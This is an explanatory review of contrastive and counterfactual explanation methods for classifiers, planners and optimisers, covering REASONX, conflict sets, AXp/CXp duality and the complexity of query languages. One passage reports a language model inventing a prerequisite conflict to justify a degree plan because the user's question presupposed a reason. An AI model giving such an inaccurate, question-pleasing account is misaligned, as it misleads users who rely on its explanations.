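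State and colleagues also used the tool to compare two versions of a model. They split an income data set in half and trained a small tree on each half to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For a 61-year-old whose predicted income was below that, the first tree changed its prediction if capital gains were above $5,095.50, and the second only if they were above $5,119. Advice to reach $5,100 would have worked with the first model and failed with the second. To avoid this, a user can require the contrast case to have the target label under both models, as in the fourth row of the table above. This works only for models the user already has, so the advice could still fail with a later version.

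The same example shows why a region can be more informative than a single point. Under the first tree, the contrast region included gains from $5,095.50 to $5,316.50 and gains above $7,055.50, but not those in between. A person who heard only about the nearest case would naturally, but wrongly, assume that any larger gain is at least as good.

Users can also ask for one contrast case that serves two different inputs, or for several contrast cases that differ from each other. To find several, the tool multiplies the cases' average distance from the input by a weight, subtracts their average distance from one another, and minimises the result. The weight sets the trade-off between closeness to the input and variety.

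Background constraints can turn the search into a test for bias. The user fixes every feature except, for example, sex, and checks whether any contrast case remains. If one does, changing only the person's sex would change the output. State and colleagues tried this on 1,000 people from the income data. For a decision tree with up to five levels of tests, changing only sex could alter the prediction for 12.0% of them and changing only age for 9.5%, while changing only race never did. They treat such results as a reason to investigate further. The test misses discrimination through other features correlated with sex or race.

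### How far to trust a surrogate

Every contrast case that REASONX finds has the target label according to the decision tree it uses. This guarantees that the model assigns the target label when the tree is the model itself, but the original model may disagree when the tree is only a surrogate. The surrogate's fidelity is the proportion of cases on which the two agree.

When State and colleagues repeated the bias test on an XGBoost model, which combines many trees, the result depended on the size of the surrogate. Changing a person's sex altered the prediction for 6.9% of people with a three-level surrogate and 4.8% with a five-level surrogate. The XGBoost model was the same each time, so at least one of these figures is wrong for that model, even though the surrogates had fidelities of 92.1% and 94.8%.

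They also compared REASONX with DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactual explanations among inputs it generates as it runs. They used both to explain an XGBoost model's predictions for 100 people in the income data. Each distance is a sum over features, scaled so that the largest possible change in each feature counts as 1.

| | Inputs with an answer | Average distance of the nearest case | Same, with race and sex fixed |
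|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, five examples per input | 100% | 0.821 | 0.532 |
| REASONX, three-level surrogate | 96% | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| REASONX, five-level surrogate | 96% | 0.047 | 0.047 |

REASONX found much closer cases and was usually faster, especially with features fixed. However, its nearest cases lie right on the surrogate's boundary between the two labels, where a small error in the surrogate is most likely to change the answer. The comparison doesn't include how many of these cases the XGBoost model gave the target label, so we can't tell how much of the advantage in distance is real. The researchers acknowledge that the distances may not be minimal for the original model.

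REASONX can check its answers against the original model. If the answer is a single case, the tool runs the model on it. If the answer is a region, the tool draws 10,000 random points from it and reports the share that receive the target label. This sampling works only if the region fixes the value of every categorical feature and sets limits on every other feature. Because the points are spread evenly across the region, they may include combinations of feature values that never occur in practice.

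High fidelity doesn't guarantee an answer either. On a set of German credit data, local surrogates, which each imitate the model only in the neighbourhood of one input, had an average fidelity of 95.2%, but REASONX found a contrast case for only 65% of the inputs. If every input in the neighbourhood has the same label, a tree can imitate the model perfectly there without containing any path to the foil. The researchers also generated these neighbourhoods without varying any categories, which in effect adds a background constraint that categories can't change, even though the user never stated it.

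State and colleagues demonstrated the tool only on tabular data with two classes, and they have not tested it with users. They say extending it to more classes would be straightforward, but users cannot yet write "any class but P", and images and text would need further work. They also point out that the nearest case is not necessarily the easiest to reach.

### Imposing the alternative on a planner or optimiser

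People also ask contrast questions about plans and schedules, where the alternative is often a change to part of the solution. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studies planning problems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as a car's speed. In his "re-model and re-plan" method, when a user asks why a plan contains one action rather than another, the program builds a hypothetical version of the problem in which every valid plan contains the suggested action. The planner solves this version, and the program compares the new plan with the original, for example by how long each takes.

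Sarwar covers eight kinds of question. A user can suggest replacing an action, doing it before or after a certain time, doing it less often, or leaving it out. She can also question the order of the actions, the plan's duration, or its length. The program adds a different constraint to the problem for each kind of question.

If the planner fails to find a hypothetical plan, the user's suggestion may still be possible, because no algorithm can decide every planning problem of this type. Sarwar therefore uses a separate analysis to try to prove that no plan exists within certain bounds.

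A proof that the alternative is impossible doesn't explain why it is impossible. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, look for the reasons by extracting the constraints that conflict with the user's suggestion. Their method applies to recommendations from an optimiser, a program that finds the best solution by some measure. One of their examples is a degree planner that chooses courses to suit a student's desired job.

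The method first turns the user's question into constraints that enforce something the solution lacks or veto something it contains. "Why isn't this course in semester 4?" enforces the course in semester 4. "Why is this course in semester 4?" vetoes it there, which is the planner's version of "any class but P". "Why this course instead of that one?" does both. The program then combines three sets of constraints:

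- the rules of the original problem
- the constraints from the user's question
- a requirement that the solution be at least as good as the recommended one, written *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*\* for a problem where lower is better

If some solution satisfies all of these constraints, the user's alternative is as good as the recommendation, and the planner could have chosen either. Otherwise, the program extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, one in which removing any constraint would resolve the conflict within the set. If the set includes the requirement *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*\*, the alternative is allowed but worse, and if it does not, the alternative breaks the rules.

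In the degree example, the recommended plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and the student asks why it isn't in semester 4. Semester 4 would be too late because of a later compulsory course, Operating Systems Programming, which runs only in autumn and can be taken no later than semester 5. Before that, she needs either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming. Both run only in spring, so she has to take one of them by semester 4. Programming Fundamentals is a prerequisite for both, so she has to take it by semester 3.

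The program builds a graph of the conflicting constraints, linking any two that share a variable, and gives each constraint a plain-language label prepared by an expert. The graph is always connected. If it split into two parts with no shared variables, each part could be satisfied separately, so both could be satisfied together and there would be no conflict. A language model then writes the explanation from the graph.

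Lera-Leri and colleagues show what can happen without this analysis. They gave a language model the degree plan and the data behind it, and asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. A plan with the course in semester 3 would have been equally good, but the model replied that moving it there would violate the prerequisites of other courses. The question implied that there must be a reason, and the model's answer followed that assumption. Their own method found no conflict, so it gave no reason.

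Earlier methods, like Sarwar's, solve the altered problem and compare the two solutions. Unlike a set of conflicting constraints, this comparison shows the user how much worse her alternative would be and what else would have to change. But when the constraints rule out her alternative, there is no second solution to compare, and only the conflict can be explained. A complete system would therefore need both methods. Finding the conflict can also be quicker: for a set of project-scheduling problems, it took a median of 3.3 seconds, while solving the original problems took 31.2 seconds.

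A problem can contain many minimal conflicts, and the solver that Lera-Leri and colleagues used returns one of them, usually but not always the smallest. Two users who ask the same question about the same plan could therefore get different explanations, both correct. In the same way, the program in Miller's dialogue could mention the spider's legs and leave out its eyes.

To test whether the graph helps, the researchers compared explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from the graph with ones it wrote from a plain list of the same constraints. With the graph, the explanations mentioned 84% of the reasons for degree plans, compared with 64% for the list. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. The graph made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons. GPT-4o was already an old model when the paper appeared in October 2026, and newer models may be better at working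 out the links without the graph.

An explanation can mention every reason and still be hard to understand. The explanations of degree plans were meant for undergraduates, but by a standard readability formula they required about 21 years of formal education, with or without the graph. The researchers plan to ask students whether the explanations are useful.

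## What do the logical definitions of contrastive explanation compute?

When a student's alternative breaks the rules of a degree plan, a minimal set of conflicting constraints explains why. The same idea works for a classifier. If we fix the bee's five feature values and require an output other than "bee", the classifier cannot satisfy both conditions. A minimal set of feature values that conflicts with the requirement is an abductive explanation, or AXp. A minimal set of feature values that we would have to stop fixing to remove the conflict is a minimal contrastive set, or CXp.

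### AXps and CXps

*From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) formally defined contrastive explanations (CXps) and showed how they relate to abductive explanations (AXps). Suppose *f*(*x*) = P, and let *x*′ be any possible input.

- A set *A* of features is sufficient for P if *f*(*x*′) = P for *every* *x*′ that agrees with *x* on all the features in *A*. An AXp is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we remove any feature from it.
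- A set *B* of features can change the output if *f*(*x*′) ≠ P for *some* *x*′ that agrees with *x* on all the features outside *B*. A CXp is a set that can change the output but no longer can if we remove any feature from it.

Their example is a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. It predicts "skip" for long books and for short follow-ups by an unknown author, and "read" for all other books. For a short, new book by a known author, it predicts "read". We can change this prediction by making the book long, or by making it a follow-up by an unknown author, so the CXps are {length} and {newness, author}. The tree always predicts "read" if the book is short and new, or if it is short and by a known author, so the AXps are {length, newness} and {length, author}.

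A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with every set in the family. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, for any classifier and input, the AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa.

They derived this from a theorem that Reiter proved in the 1980s about diagnosing faults, but there is also a short direct argument. A set *A* is sufficient exactly when changing only the features outside *A* cannot change the output. This means that no CXp lies wholly outside *A*, so *A* contains a feature from every CXp. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the CXps, and the minimal ones are the AXps. Similarly, changing only the features in a set *B* can change the output exactly when the features outside *B* are not sufficient, which means that *B* contains a feature from every AXp.

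The duality is also useful for checking a list of AXps. The paper gives {length, newness} as the only AXp for this book, but {length, author} is also one. If {length, newness} were the only AXp, newness alone would be a CXp, but a short follow-up by a known author is still classified as "read".

In practice, CXps tend to be smaller than AXps. Ignatiev and colleagues computed all CXps and AXps for models trained on six data sets, for tasks such as predicting income or detecting spam. Average CXp sizes ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 features across the data sets, and average AXp sizes from 1.9 to 7.5. Very small CXps can expose a model's shortcuts. For a classifier that separated real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, many single-pixel CXps lay along the edges of the image. The generator had left a few grey pixels there, and the classifier had apparently learned to rely on them.

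### CXps for a named foil

In the arthropod table, each of the bee's five features is a CXp by itself, because changing it gives "Unknown". Only the full set of features hits all five CXps, so it is the only AXp.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a set of lecture notes, presents the CXp as an answer to why the prediction isn't some other class, whichever class that might be. For the bee, the other class is always "Unknown", so neither result concerns flies.

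To ask about flies, we replace *f*(*x*′) ≠ P in the definition of a CXp with *f*(*x*′) = Q. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) describes this change as simple, and Ignatiev and colleagues explain how to compute the result, which they call a targeted contrastive explanation. The program starts with every feature free and checks that some input gets the label "fly". It then goes through the features one at a time, fixing each at the bee's value if "fly" remains possible and leaving it free otherwise:

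1. Six legs: a fly can have six legs, so the program fixes this value.
2. Stinger: no fly has one, so this feature stays free.
3. Five eyes: the program fixes this value.
4. Compound eyes: the program fixes this value too.
5. Four wings: no fly has four, so this feature stays free.

The features still free at the end, the stinger and the wings, form the CXp. This is the only CXp for this foil because the table contains only one fly.

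Ignatiev and colleagues state that their duality doesn't cover targeted CXps. It fails if we keep the AXps for "bee", since the set of all five features is not a minimal hitting set of {stinger, wings}. But we can get a duality for any named foil by changing what the AXps must guarantee. We define a second classifier *g* that outputs "Q" when *f*(*x*′) = Q and "not Q" otherwise. Since *f*(*x*) = P, *g* outputs "not Q" for the actual input. The CXps of *g* are the CXps of *f* for the foil Q, so the original theorem, applied to *g*, covers them. Their minimal hitting sets are the minimal sets of feature values that guarantee "not Q".

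| Foil for the bee | CXps | Minimal guarantees against the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Anything else | Each of the five features alone | All five features together |
| "Fly" | {stinger, wings} | {stinger}; {wings} |
| "Beetle" | {stinger, number of eyes, wings} | {stinger}; {number of eyes}; {wings} |
| "Moth" | None | The empty set |

An animal with four wings is never labelled "fly" in this table, whatever its other features, so the everyday answer "because it has four wings" fully explains why the output was not "fly". The reply that an animal is a spider rather than a beetle because it has eight legs makes sense for the same reason. Although the set {legs} is not a CXp for the foil "beetle", having eight legs rules out that label, as does each of the three other differences that the program in Miller's dialogue could have mentioned.

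The foil in the last row, "moth", is impossible because no change can produce it. There is therefore no CXp, and we can rule the label out without knowing anything about the animal.

A guarantee can need more features when a class has several kinds of member. Suppose the table had a second kind of fly, with six legs, no stinger, three compound eyes and four wings. The CXps for "fly" would then be {stinger, wings} and {stinger, number of eyes}, and their minimal hitting sets would be {stinger} and {wings, number of eyes}. Four wings alone would no longer rule out a fly, but four wings and five eyes together would. Real image classifiers deal with many different flies, so "because of the wings" may help explain why an image wasn't classified as a fly even if the wings alone don't guarantee that result.

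This approach also resolves the ambiguity in naming several foils, because a guarantee against "fly or beetle" must exclude both. In the original table, either the stinger or the four wings alone would exclude both.

### A reason for P and a matching reason for Q

A condition that guarantees Q is false is not always a reason for P. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example about seabirds. A bird counts as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It counts as a seagull if it has no pouch, is less than a metre in size, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird in question has a pouch, a white body and webbed feet. It is at least a metre in size and has no grey wing.

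Suppose we ask why a bird is classified as a pelican rather than a seagull. The CXp for "seagull" is {pouch, size}, so the bird's size alone guarantees "not seagull". But size has no effect on whether a bird is classified as a pelican, so "because it's too big" explains only why the bird isn't a seagull. Lipton's Difference Condition requires a cause of P (here, that the bird is a pelican), so it rules this answer out.

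Geibinger and colleagues took Lipton's account as partial inspiration and require a reason for each side. Their answers consist of three formulas: θ, which applies to the fact; θ′, which applies to the contrast case; and χ, a context that the two share. When there are two actual inputs, *x* and *x*′, the formulas must satisfy

*x* ⊨ θ ∧ χ ⊨ P ∧ ¬Q

*x*′ ⊨ θ′ ∧ χ ⊨ ¬P ∧ Q

Here ⊨ means "logically implies", and *x* and *x*′ stand for descriptions of the two inputs. In the first line, θ and χ are true of *x* and together guarantee that P holds and Q does not. The second line does the same for *x*′, with P and Q exchanged. The formulas include ¬Q and ¬P because the framework follows Lipton in allowing a fact and a foil that could both have been true.

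Many triples can satisfy these conditions. The best triple has the smallest total length, measured by how many times its three formulas mention a feature. If several tie, the best is the one with the longest χ, which moves whatever the cases have in common into the shared context. For example, "cannot fly" does not help explain why one animal is a cat and another a dog, but it might still belong in χ because it separates both from crows.

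The framework covers five problems.

| Problem | What the user supplies | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | Two inputs | A reason why one got P and a matching reason why the other got Q |
| Global contrastive explanation | Two classes | A full definition of each class, with the common part stated once |
| Minimal separator | Two classes | One shortest statement that is true of every P and false of every Q |
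| Counterfactual contrastive explanation | One input and a foil | A reason for P and a matching reason that would give Q, as short as possible |
| Counterfactual difference | One input and a foil | A full description of the input and a matching reason that would give Q |

The contrastive explanation problem encodes bi-factual questions, and the two counterfactual problems encode "rather than" questions.

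The global problem compares classes as wholes. Suppose a device has three switches, P means that exactly two are on, and Q means that exactly one is on. In the answer, θ is "at least two are on", θ′ is "at least two are off", and χ is "at least one is on and at least one is off". Adding χ to θ gives exactly P, and adding it to θ′ gives exactly Q. The minimal separator for the same two classes is θ alone.

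For the bee and the fly, four of the five problems have the same answer if we allow only plain lists of feature values. The reason for "bee" is a stinger and four wings, the reason for "fly" is no stinger and two wings, and the shared context is six legs and five compound eyes. The answers match because each class has only one member and guaranteeing either label requires all five features. The exception is the minimal separator, which is either "has a stinger" or "has four wings".

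### The smallest change and the shortest reasons

The two counterfactual problems have different answers for the pelican. The table gives both as plain lists.

| | Counterfactual difference | Counterfactual contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| θ, for "pelican" | Pouch, not small | Pouch |
| θ′, for "seagull" | No pouch, small | No pouch, small, grey wing |
| χ, shared context | White body, webbed feet, no grey wing | None |
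| Feature mentions | 7 | 4 |
| Features of the bird that change | 2 | 3 |

The smallest change that would make this bird a seagull is to remove its pouch and make it small, since it already has a white body and webbed feet. But a reason for "seagull" that relies on these two changed features has to mention both, so the shortest triple using them has five mentions. A reason based on the grey wing needs only one mention, so the shortest triple overall uses the grey wing, even though this bird has no grey wing and wouldn't need one to be a seagull.

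The smaller change seems better for somebody looking at this particular bird, who might otherwise conclude that its wing colour was part of the problem. However, the counterfactual difference describes the whole input, including features that don't matter. In a case study on identifying types of glass, its description of the actual input covered all seven features, while the counterfactual contrastive explanation needed only three to explain the fact.

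The tie-breaking rule can also make an answer harder to read. For the counterfactual difference, Geibinger and colleagues' output puts only the pouch in θ and only the small size in θ′, and adds "no pouch or not small" to the shared context χ. This answer is logically equivalent to the plain lists and has the same total length, but the rule selects it because its χ is longer. In their case studies of the two counterfactual problems, the researchers allowed only plain lists.

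The case studies used decision trees trained on data about irises, wine and glass. In all three, both counterfactual problems led to the same changes, so disagreements like the one over the pelican may be uncommon, although three inputs are very few. The iris had a petal between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, and the tree labelled it versicolor. In the computed answer, a wider petal would have changed the label to virginica. The paper's discussion gives a longer petal instead, but under the paper's class formulas, a longer petal alone would not have changed the label.

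When all features are yes-or-no and the user gives a value for each, the counterfactual difference always finds the smallest change that produces Q without P, if one exists. A feature that changes must appear at least twice in the triple, once with each value, and a feature that stays the same at least once. With *m* features and *k* changes, the total length is therefore at least *m* + *k*. Plain lists achieve this minimum, so the shortest triple has the smallest *k*. For the pelican, *m* is 5 and *k* is 2, which gives the total of 7.

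If Q is "not P", the changed features form a smallest CXp, which is a stronger requirement than being a CXp. In the book example, {length} and {newness, author} are both CXps because neither contains a superfluous feature, but only {length} is a smallest one. The same result gives a smallest CXp for a named foil, since the length calculation doesn't depend on what Q is.

### Shared features when there is no table

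Facts about people and their relationships are harder to align than the features in a table. Description logics are formal languages for stating such facts and general rules. Medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT use these languages to classify entities.

Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, consider a company that hires anyone who is qualified and an AI expert. Anyone who publishes or works on an AI topic is an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on mathematics. The rules imply that the company hires Alice, but they don't imply that it hires Bob. Bob asks why she got the job and he didn't.

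The method first finds a justification for the fact, meaning a minimal set of facts and rules that implies it. For Alice, this set includes her qualification, her publications on machine learning and the rule about publishing. The method then looks for missing facts that would make the foil true, such as Bob publishing on machine learning, and uses them to build a justification for the foil. Finally, it removes whatever the two justifications share, including identical rules and any statements that become identical when we replace "Alice" with "Bob", such as the ones about their qualifications.

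The explanation keeps what remains in three separate parts:

- facts and rules that only Alice's case needs
- true facts and rules that only Bob's case would need
- the missing facts about Bob

Here the first part contains Alice's publications on machine learning, the second is empty, and the third contains the corresponding publications that Bob lacks. Separating true facts from missing ones matters because a plain list of differences could make it seem that Bob had published on machine learning.

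Bob would also have got the job if he *worked* on machine learning. But that justification uses a different rule from Alice's, which leaves more statements without a counterpart on the other side. Mahmood and colleagues count these statements and prefer the explanation with the fewest. The count is 0 for publishing and 4 for working, so the method gives Bob the explanation about publishing, because Alice qualified as an AI expert through her publications. The preferred explanation is not always the shortest, because a short reason for the foil can be harder to compare with the reason for the fact than a longer one that uses the same concepts.

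The foil can also concern the same individual, as in "why is Bob a theorist rather than an AI expert?" The method then treats two rules as similar if they differ only in which of these concepts they lead to.

*Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared features in the explanation, as Geibinger and colleagues do with χ. In its version of the story, an employer interviews anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal. A person is qualified if they have funding or lead a research group. Alice has published in the journal AIJ, leads a group and has funding. Bob has published at AAAI, which the knowledge base doesn't list as a journal, and has no recorded funding.

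If we explain the two cases separately, we might say that Alice published in a journal and leads a group, and that Bob would have had an interview if AAAI were a journal and he had funding. Both explanations are true, but they are hard to compare because they describe different ways of being qualified. Koopmann and colleagues instead describe both people with one pattern that contains variables: *x* published at *y*, *y* is a journal, and *x* has funding from *z*. Here *y* is AIJ for Alice and AAAI for Bob. The first condition holds for both people and is the commonality, while the other two hold only for Alice and are the difference. Because the variables pair AIJ with AAAI, they also determine which parts of the two cases correspond, a question Lipton left open.

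Some alternatives contradict what we know. For example, Bob is a postdoc, and under the rules a postdoc cannot lead a group. The explanation can still use Alice's group if it adds a conflict set, which lists the facts that would have to be false. The explanation is then that Bob would have had an interview if AAAI were a journal and he led the group, but he can't lead it because he is a postdoc. Mahmood and colleagues also include conflict sets.

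The explanation about funding and the one about the group have equally small differences by Koopmann and colleagues' criterion. Minimising conflicts favours the funding explanation, while maximising commonality favours the group explanation. But the only extra commonality is that Alice's group is a group, which gives Bob no information about himself. Avoiding the conflict therefore seems better here, and a long list of shared features doesn't indicate a good explanation unless the features are informative.

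### What a counterfactual explanation adds to a CXp

Unlike a CXp, a counterfactual explanation gives the new values of the changed features, but researchers disagree about what else separates the two.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats a contrastive explanation (CXp) as a counterfactual explanation in which every cited feature must be necessary. If changing either of two features alone would alter the output, a counterfactual explanation may cite both, but a CXp may not. When an explanation cites only one feature, the two notions are the same.

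*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) emphasises a different contrast, between CXps and the theory of counterfactuals developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. A CXp requires only one input with a different output, which the paper calls a witness. In Stalnaker and Lewis's theory, "if A had been true, the output would have been different" is a claim about all the closest cases in which A is true. To build an explanation on this theory, a program can list every input that has a different output and differs from the actual input in as few features as possible. For the bee, the list would have to include a bee with five legs, one with seven, one with eight and so on. The list never ends if any whole number is a possible number of legs, although a short formula could summarise it.

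They propose a compromise, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation (CFXp). It has three parts: the features to change, a witness that gives their new values, and a support, which is a set of other features that must keep their actual values. Together, the new values and the support guarantee a different output, whatever values the remaining features take. In a targeted CFXp, the guaranteed output is the named foil.

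A program can build a targeted CFXp from the two kinds of minimal set. For the pelican and the foil "seagull", it would proceed as follows:

1. Find a CXp for the foil and a witness. The CXp is {pouch, size}, and the witness is a small bird with no pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing.
2. Find an AXp for the witness's label that includes the changed features. "No pouch, small, white body, webbed feet" guarantees "seagull", and we cannot drop any of the four.
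3. Remove the changed features from that AXp. The white body and webbed feet remain, and they are the support.

The result is that this bird would be a seagull if it had no pouch and were small, as long as it kept its white body and webbed feet, whatever its wings looked like. This explanation keeps the smallest change and leaves out the irrelevant wing. The same reason for "seagull" came up in the search for the shortest pair of reasons, but the grey wing was chosen there because it needed one fewer mention. But a CFXp contains no reason for "pelican", so it doesn't provide the two-sided answer that Geibinger and colleagues require.

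Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva prove that CFXps and CXps have the same minimal sets of changed features, whether or not the user names a foil, so the guarantee does not affect which features an explanation lists for change. How much the guarantee covers depends on the classifier. For the bee and the fly, the support contains all three unchanged features, so no feature can vary and the guarantee covers only one animal.

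Tests of the method covered 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets, with a time limit of five minutes for each explanation. For models made of many decision trees, the median time to find a CFXp was half a second, and every search finished. Listing all the closest cases exceeded the limit for 428 predictions. The completed lists had a median of 19 cases and a maximum of 17,697. On average, a CFXp left 58.3% of the features free to vary for the tree models but only 17.4% for small neural networks, so the guarantees for the networks were much narrower.

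The researchers also tried adding a guarantee to the output of DiCE, the search tool that State and colleagues compared with REASONX. They computed an AXp for the label of each input that DiCE found for the tree models. In 22.6% of cases, the AXp left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so DiCE's output would have shown users a change that the guaranteed result didn't depend on.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva suggest that targeting a specific class may be more useful than accepting any other class. Nine of their data sets have more than two classes, but in the comparison with tools such as DiCE, their method looked for any different output. The experiments therefore show that the guarantees are practical to compute, but don't measure how much targeting a specific class would increase the computation time or the number of features.

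## What must a formal language be able to express, and at what computational cost?

Each definition so far handles some contrast questions and fails on others. We can use these failures to list what a formal language would need to express all of the questions. Some of these requirements add almost no computation, while others can make an exact answer infeasible to compute for a large model.

### Nine requirements

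A formal language must be able to express "fly" as a foil distinct from "not bee" to represent the question "Why bee rather than fly?" If it can express only that the output changes, the answer is about "Unknown" instead of "fly" and includes all five features. For "Why bee rather than fly or beetle?", the language must also be able to express a set of foils and specify whether the answer must address one of them or both.

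To express the question of why image J was classified as "bee" while image K was classified as "fly", a formal language must be able to represent both images, because the image closest to J that is classified as "fly" may look nothing like K. Background constraints can sometimes substitute for a second input. For example, if they restrict each feature to its value in J or its value in K, every change that switches J's label to "fly" uses values from K.

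Answering "Why does this image get 'bee' now, when it got 'fly' last month?" requires a second model. Geibinger and colleagues pair a reason for the fact with a matching reason for the contrast case, and they require the first input to be P and not Q, and the second to be Q and not P. The same image can't meet both conditions, because each version of the model gives it one label. If we treat the version as an extra feature, however, the two reasons are "new version" and "old version". The shared context is then a condition on the image under which the new version always gives "bee" and the old one always gives "fly", which is more informative than saying only that the model has changed.

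If Bob asks why the company hired Alice and not him, he will find two unrelated reasons hard to compare, so the language must be able to express a context that both reasons share. Geibinger and colleagues encourage a shared context by counting it only once when they measure an answer's length, so moving a condition that both reasons need into the context makes the answer shorter. If they counted the context once per reason, moving the condition would not shorten the answer. When comparing two whole classes, the part of the answer meant for differences could then include things that the classes have in common.

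Background constraints affect which reasons are correct. Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers*, describe a medicine that doctors may prescribe to anyone with flu except pregnant women. "He has flu and is a man" is a complete reason for prescribing it to a man, but only if the program has the constraint that men can't be pregnant. The constraint also changes the contrastive answer. Changing pregnancy alone would otherwise be enough for a refusal, but the constraint rules out that change because it would produce a pregnant man. The minimal contrastive sets (CXps) are therefore {flu} and {pregnancy, gender}.

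A preference order is most clearly needed when many answers are correct. Suppose nine people vote, five votes win, and a candidate with two votes asks why she lost. By a formula from Cooper and Marques-Silva, there are 35 CXps, one for each group of three people who could have switched to her. All 35 have the same size, so a built-in preference for short answers can't rank them. She needs to be able to supply her own order, for example one that favours the voters who nearly chose her.

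The question "Why bee rather than moth?" needs its own reply, because no input can produce the label "moth". In logic, a contradiction implies everything, so "it has six legs and doesn't have six legs" would guarantee "moth". Geibinger and colleagues block this by requiring that the reason for the foil can be true. Their method returns "error" if no answer exists, but also if the image never had the label "bee", or if the foil is a special case of the fact, as in "why an insect rather than a bee?" They fix the last case by changing the fact to "an insect that isn't a bee". A helpful program would have to check separately which of these problems caused the error.

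Two people can ask the same question with different gaps in their knowledge, so the language needs to represent what the questioner already knows.

The table compares five formalisms. "Stated" means the researchers define or demonstrate the feature, and "inferred" means it follows from their definitions, sometimes with a recoding like the one for model versions. The last column covers Opt-FOIL, a query language from *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026).

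| Requirement | Miller's causal definition | REASONX | CXps and CFXps | Geibinger and colleagues | Opt-FOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil distinct from "not P" | Stated | No | Stated | Stated | No |
| Set of foils | Inferred | No | Inferred | Inferred | No |
| Second input | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Stated | Stated |
| Second model or time | Stated | Stated | No | Inferred | Inferred |
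| Shared context | No | No | Inferred | Stated | No |
| Background constraints | No | Stated | Stated | Inferred | Inferred |
| User's own preference order | No | Stated | No | No | Stated |
| Distinct reply for an impossible foil | Stated | Inferred | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Questioner's knowledge | Stated | No | No | No | In part |

REASONX and Opt-FOIL fail the first two rows only because they are limited to models with two classes. Miller's definition is the only one that fully accounts for what the questioner knows, but it has no background constraints and no choice of preference order. The nine requirements are compatible, so the main obstacle to combining them is the amount of computation needed to find the answers.

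### A query language for explanations

Arenas and colleagues borrow an idea from databases, where a user writes a query describing the data she wants and the system determines how to retrieve it. Similarly, a user could describe the explanation she wants in a general language, so researchers wouldn't need a new algorithm for every kind of explanation.

Their starting point is FOIL, which *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) introduced as a deliberately "minimal" language. The name stands for "first-order interpretability logic" and has nothing to do with Lipton's foils. FOIL applies to models with yes-or-no features and two outputs, positive and negative. Its variables stand for partial instances, which are lists that give each feature the value 1, the value 0 or no value, written ⊥. It has two predicates:

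- Pos(*x*) is true if *x* gives every feature a value and the model's output for *x* is positive.
- *x* ⊆ *y* is true if *y* agrees with *x* on every feature to which *x* gives a value.

Users can combine these with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". For example, Full(*x*), which means that *x* has no gaps, is short for ∀*y* (*x* ⊆ *y* → *y* ⊆ *x*). Every way of filling the gaps in *x* leads to a positive output if

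AllPos(*x*) := ∀*y* ((*x* ⊆ *y* ∧ Full(*y*)) → Pos(*y*)).

AllNeg(*x*) is the same for negative outputs. For example, in a loan rule from Cooper and Marques-Silva, a bank lends to a couple if at least one partner earns enough and at least one is young enough. If we list the two salaries and then the two ages, (1, 1, 0, 0) represents a couple who both earn enough but are both too old. AllPos is true of (1, ⊥, 1, ⊥) because one high enough salary and one young enough partner guarantee the loan whatever the other values are.

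FOIL can define a minimal guarantee of an output (an AXp), but Arenas and colleagues proved that it can't define a *smallest* one, even for decision trees. FOIL can use the relation ⊆ to test whether one list contains another, but it can't compare the sizes of two lists when neither contains the other.

The proof uses a tree whose output is positive if the first *n* features are all 1 or the last *p* features are all 1. The instance in which every feature is 1 has two AXps, one for each block. The second block is a smallest AXp when *p* = *n*, but not when *p* = *n* + 1. For any FOIL formula, a large enough *n* gives the formula the same truth value in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

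### What makes a question hard

FOIL's other problem is how much computation it requires. Researchers measure this with complexity classes, which describe how the work grows as the model gets larger. A practical way to interpret these classes is by how often a program would have to call a SAT solver, a tool that finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

| Class | A typical task | Work for a SAT solver |
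|---|---|---|
| P | Find the label that a decision tree gives an image | None, since a simple program is fast enough |
| NP | Decide whether any animal with two wings gets "fly" | One call, which finds an example if there is one |
| coNP | Decide whether four wings rule out "fly" | One call, which looks for a counterexample |
| Boolean hierarchy | Decide a fixed combination of questions like the last two | A fixed number of calls |
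| FP^NP | Find the fly nearest to this bee | A number of calls that grows polynomially, for example with the square of the number of features |
| Σ₂ᵖ, the second level | Given a model and any number *k*, decide whether some *k* feature values guarantee "bee" | More than any polynomial number of calls, under standard assumptions |

The last task is harder because it combines "there is" with "for every". Checking even one suggested set of *k* feature values takes a solver call, because the set must give "bee" for every possible value of the other features. If *k* were always three, a program could check every set of three with a polynomial number of calls, but the number of sets grows much faster when *k* can grow with the model. Each higher level of the polynomial hierarchy adds another switch between "there is" and "for every".

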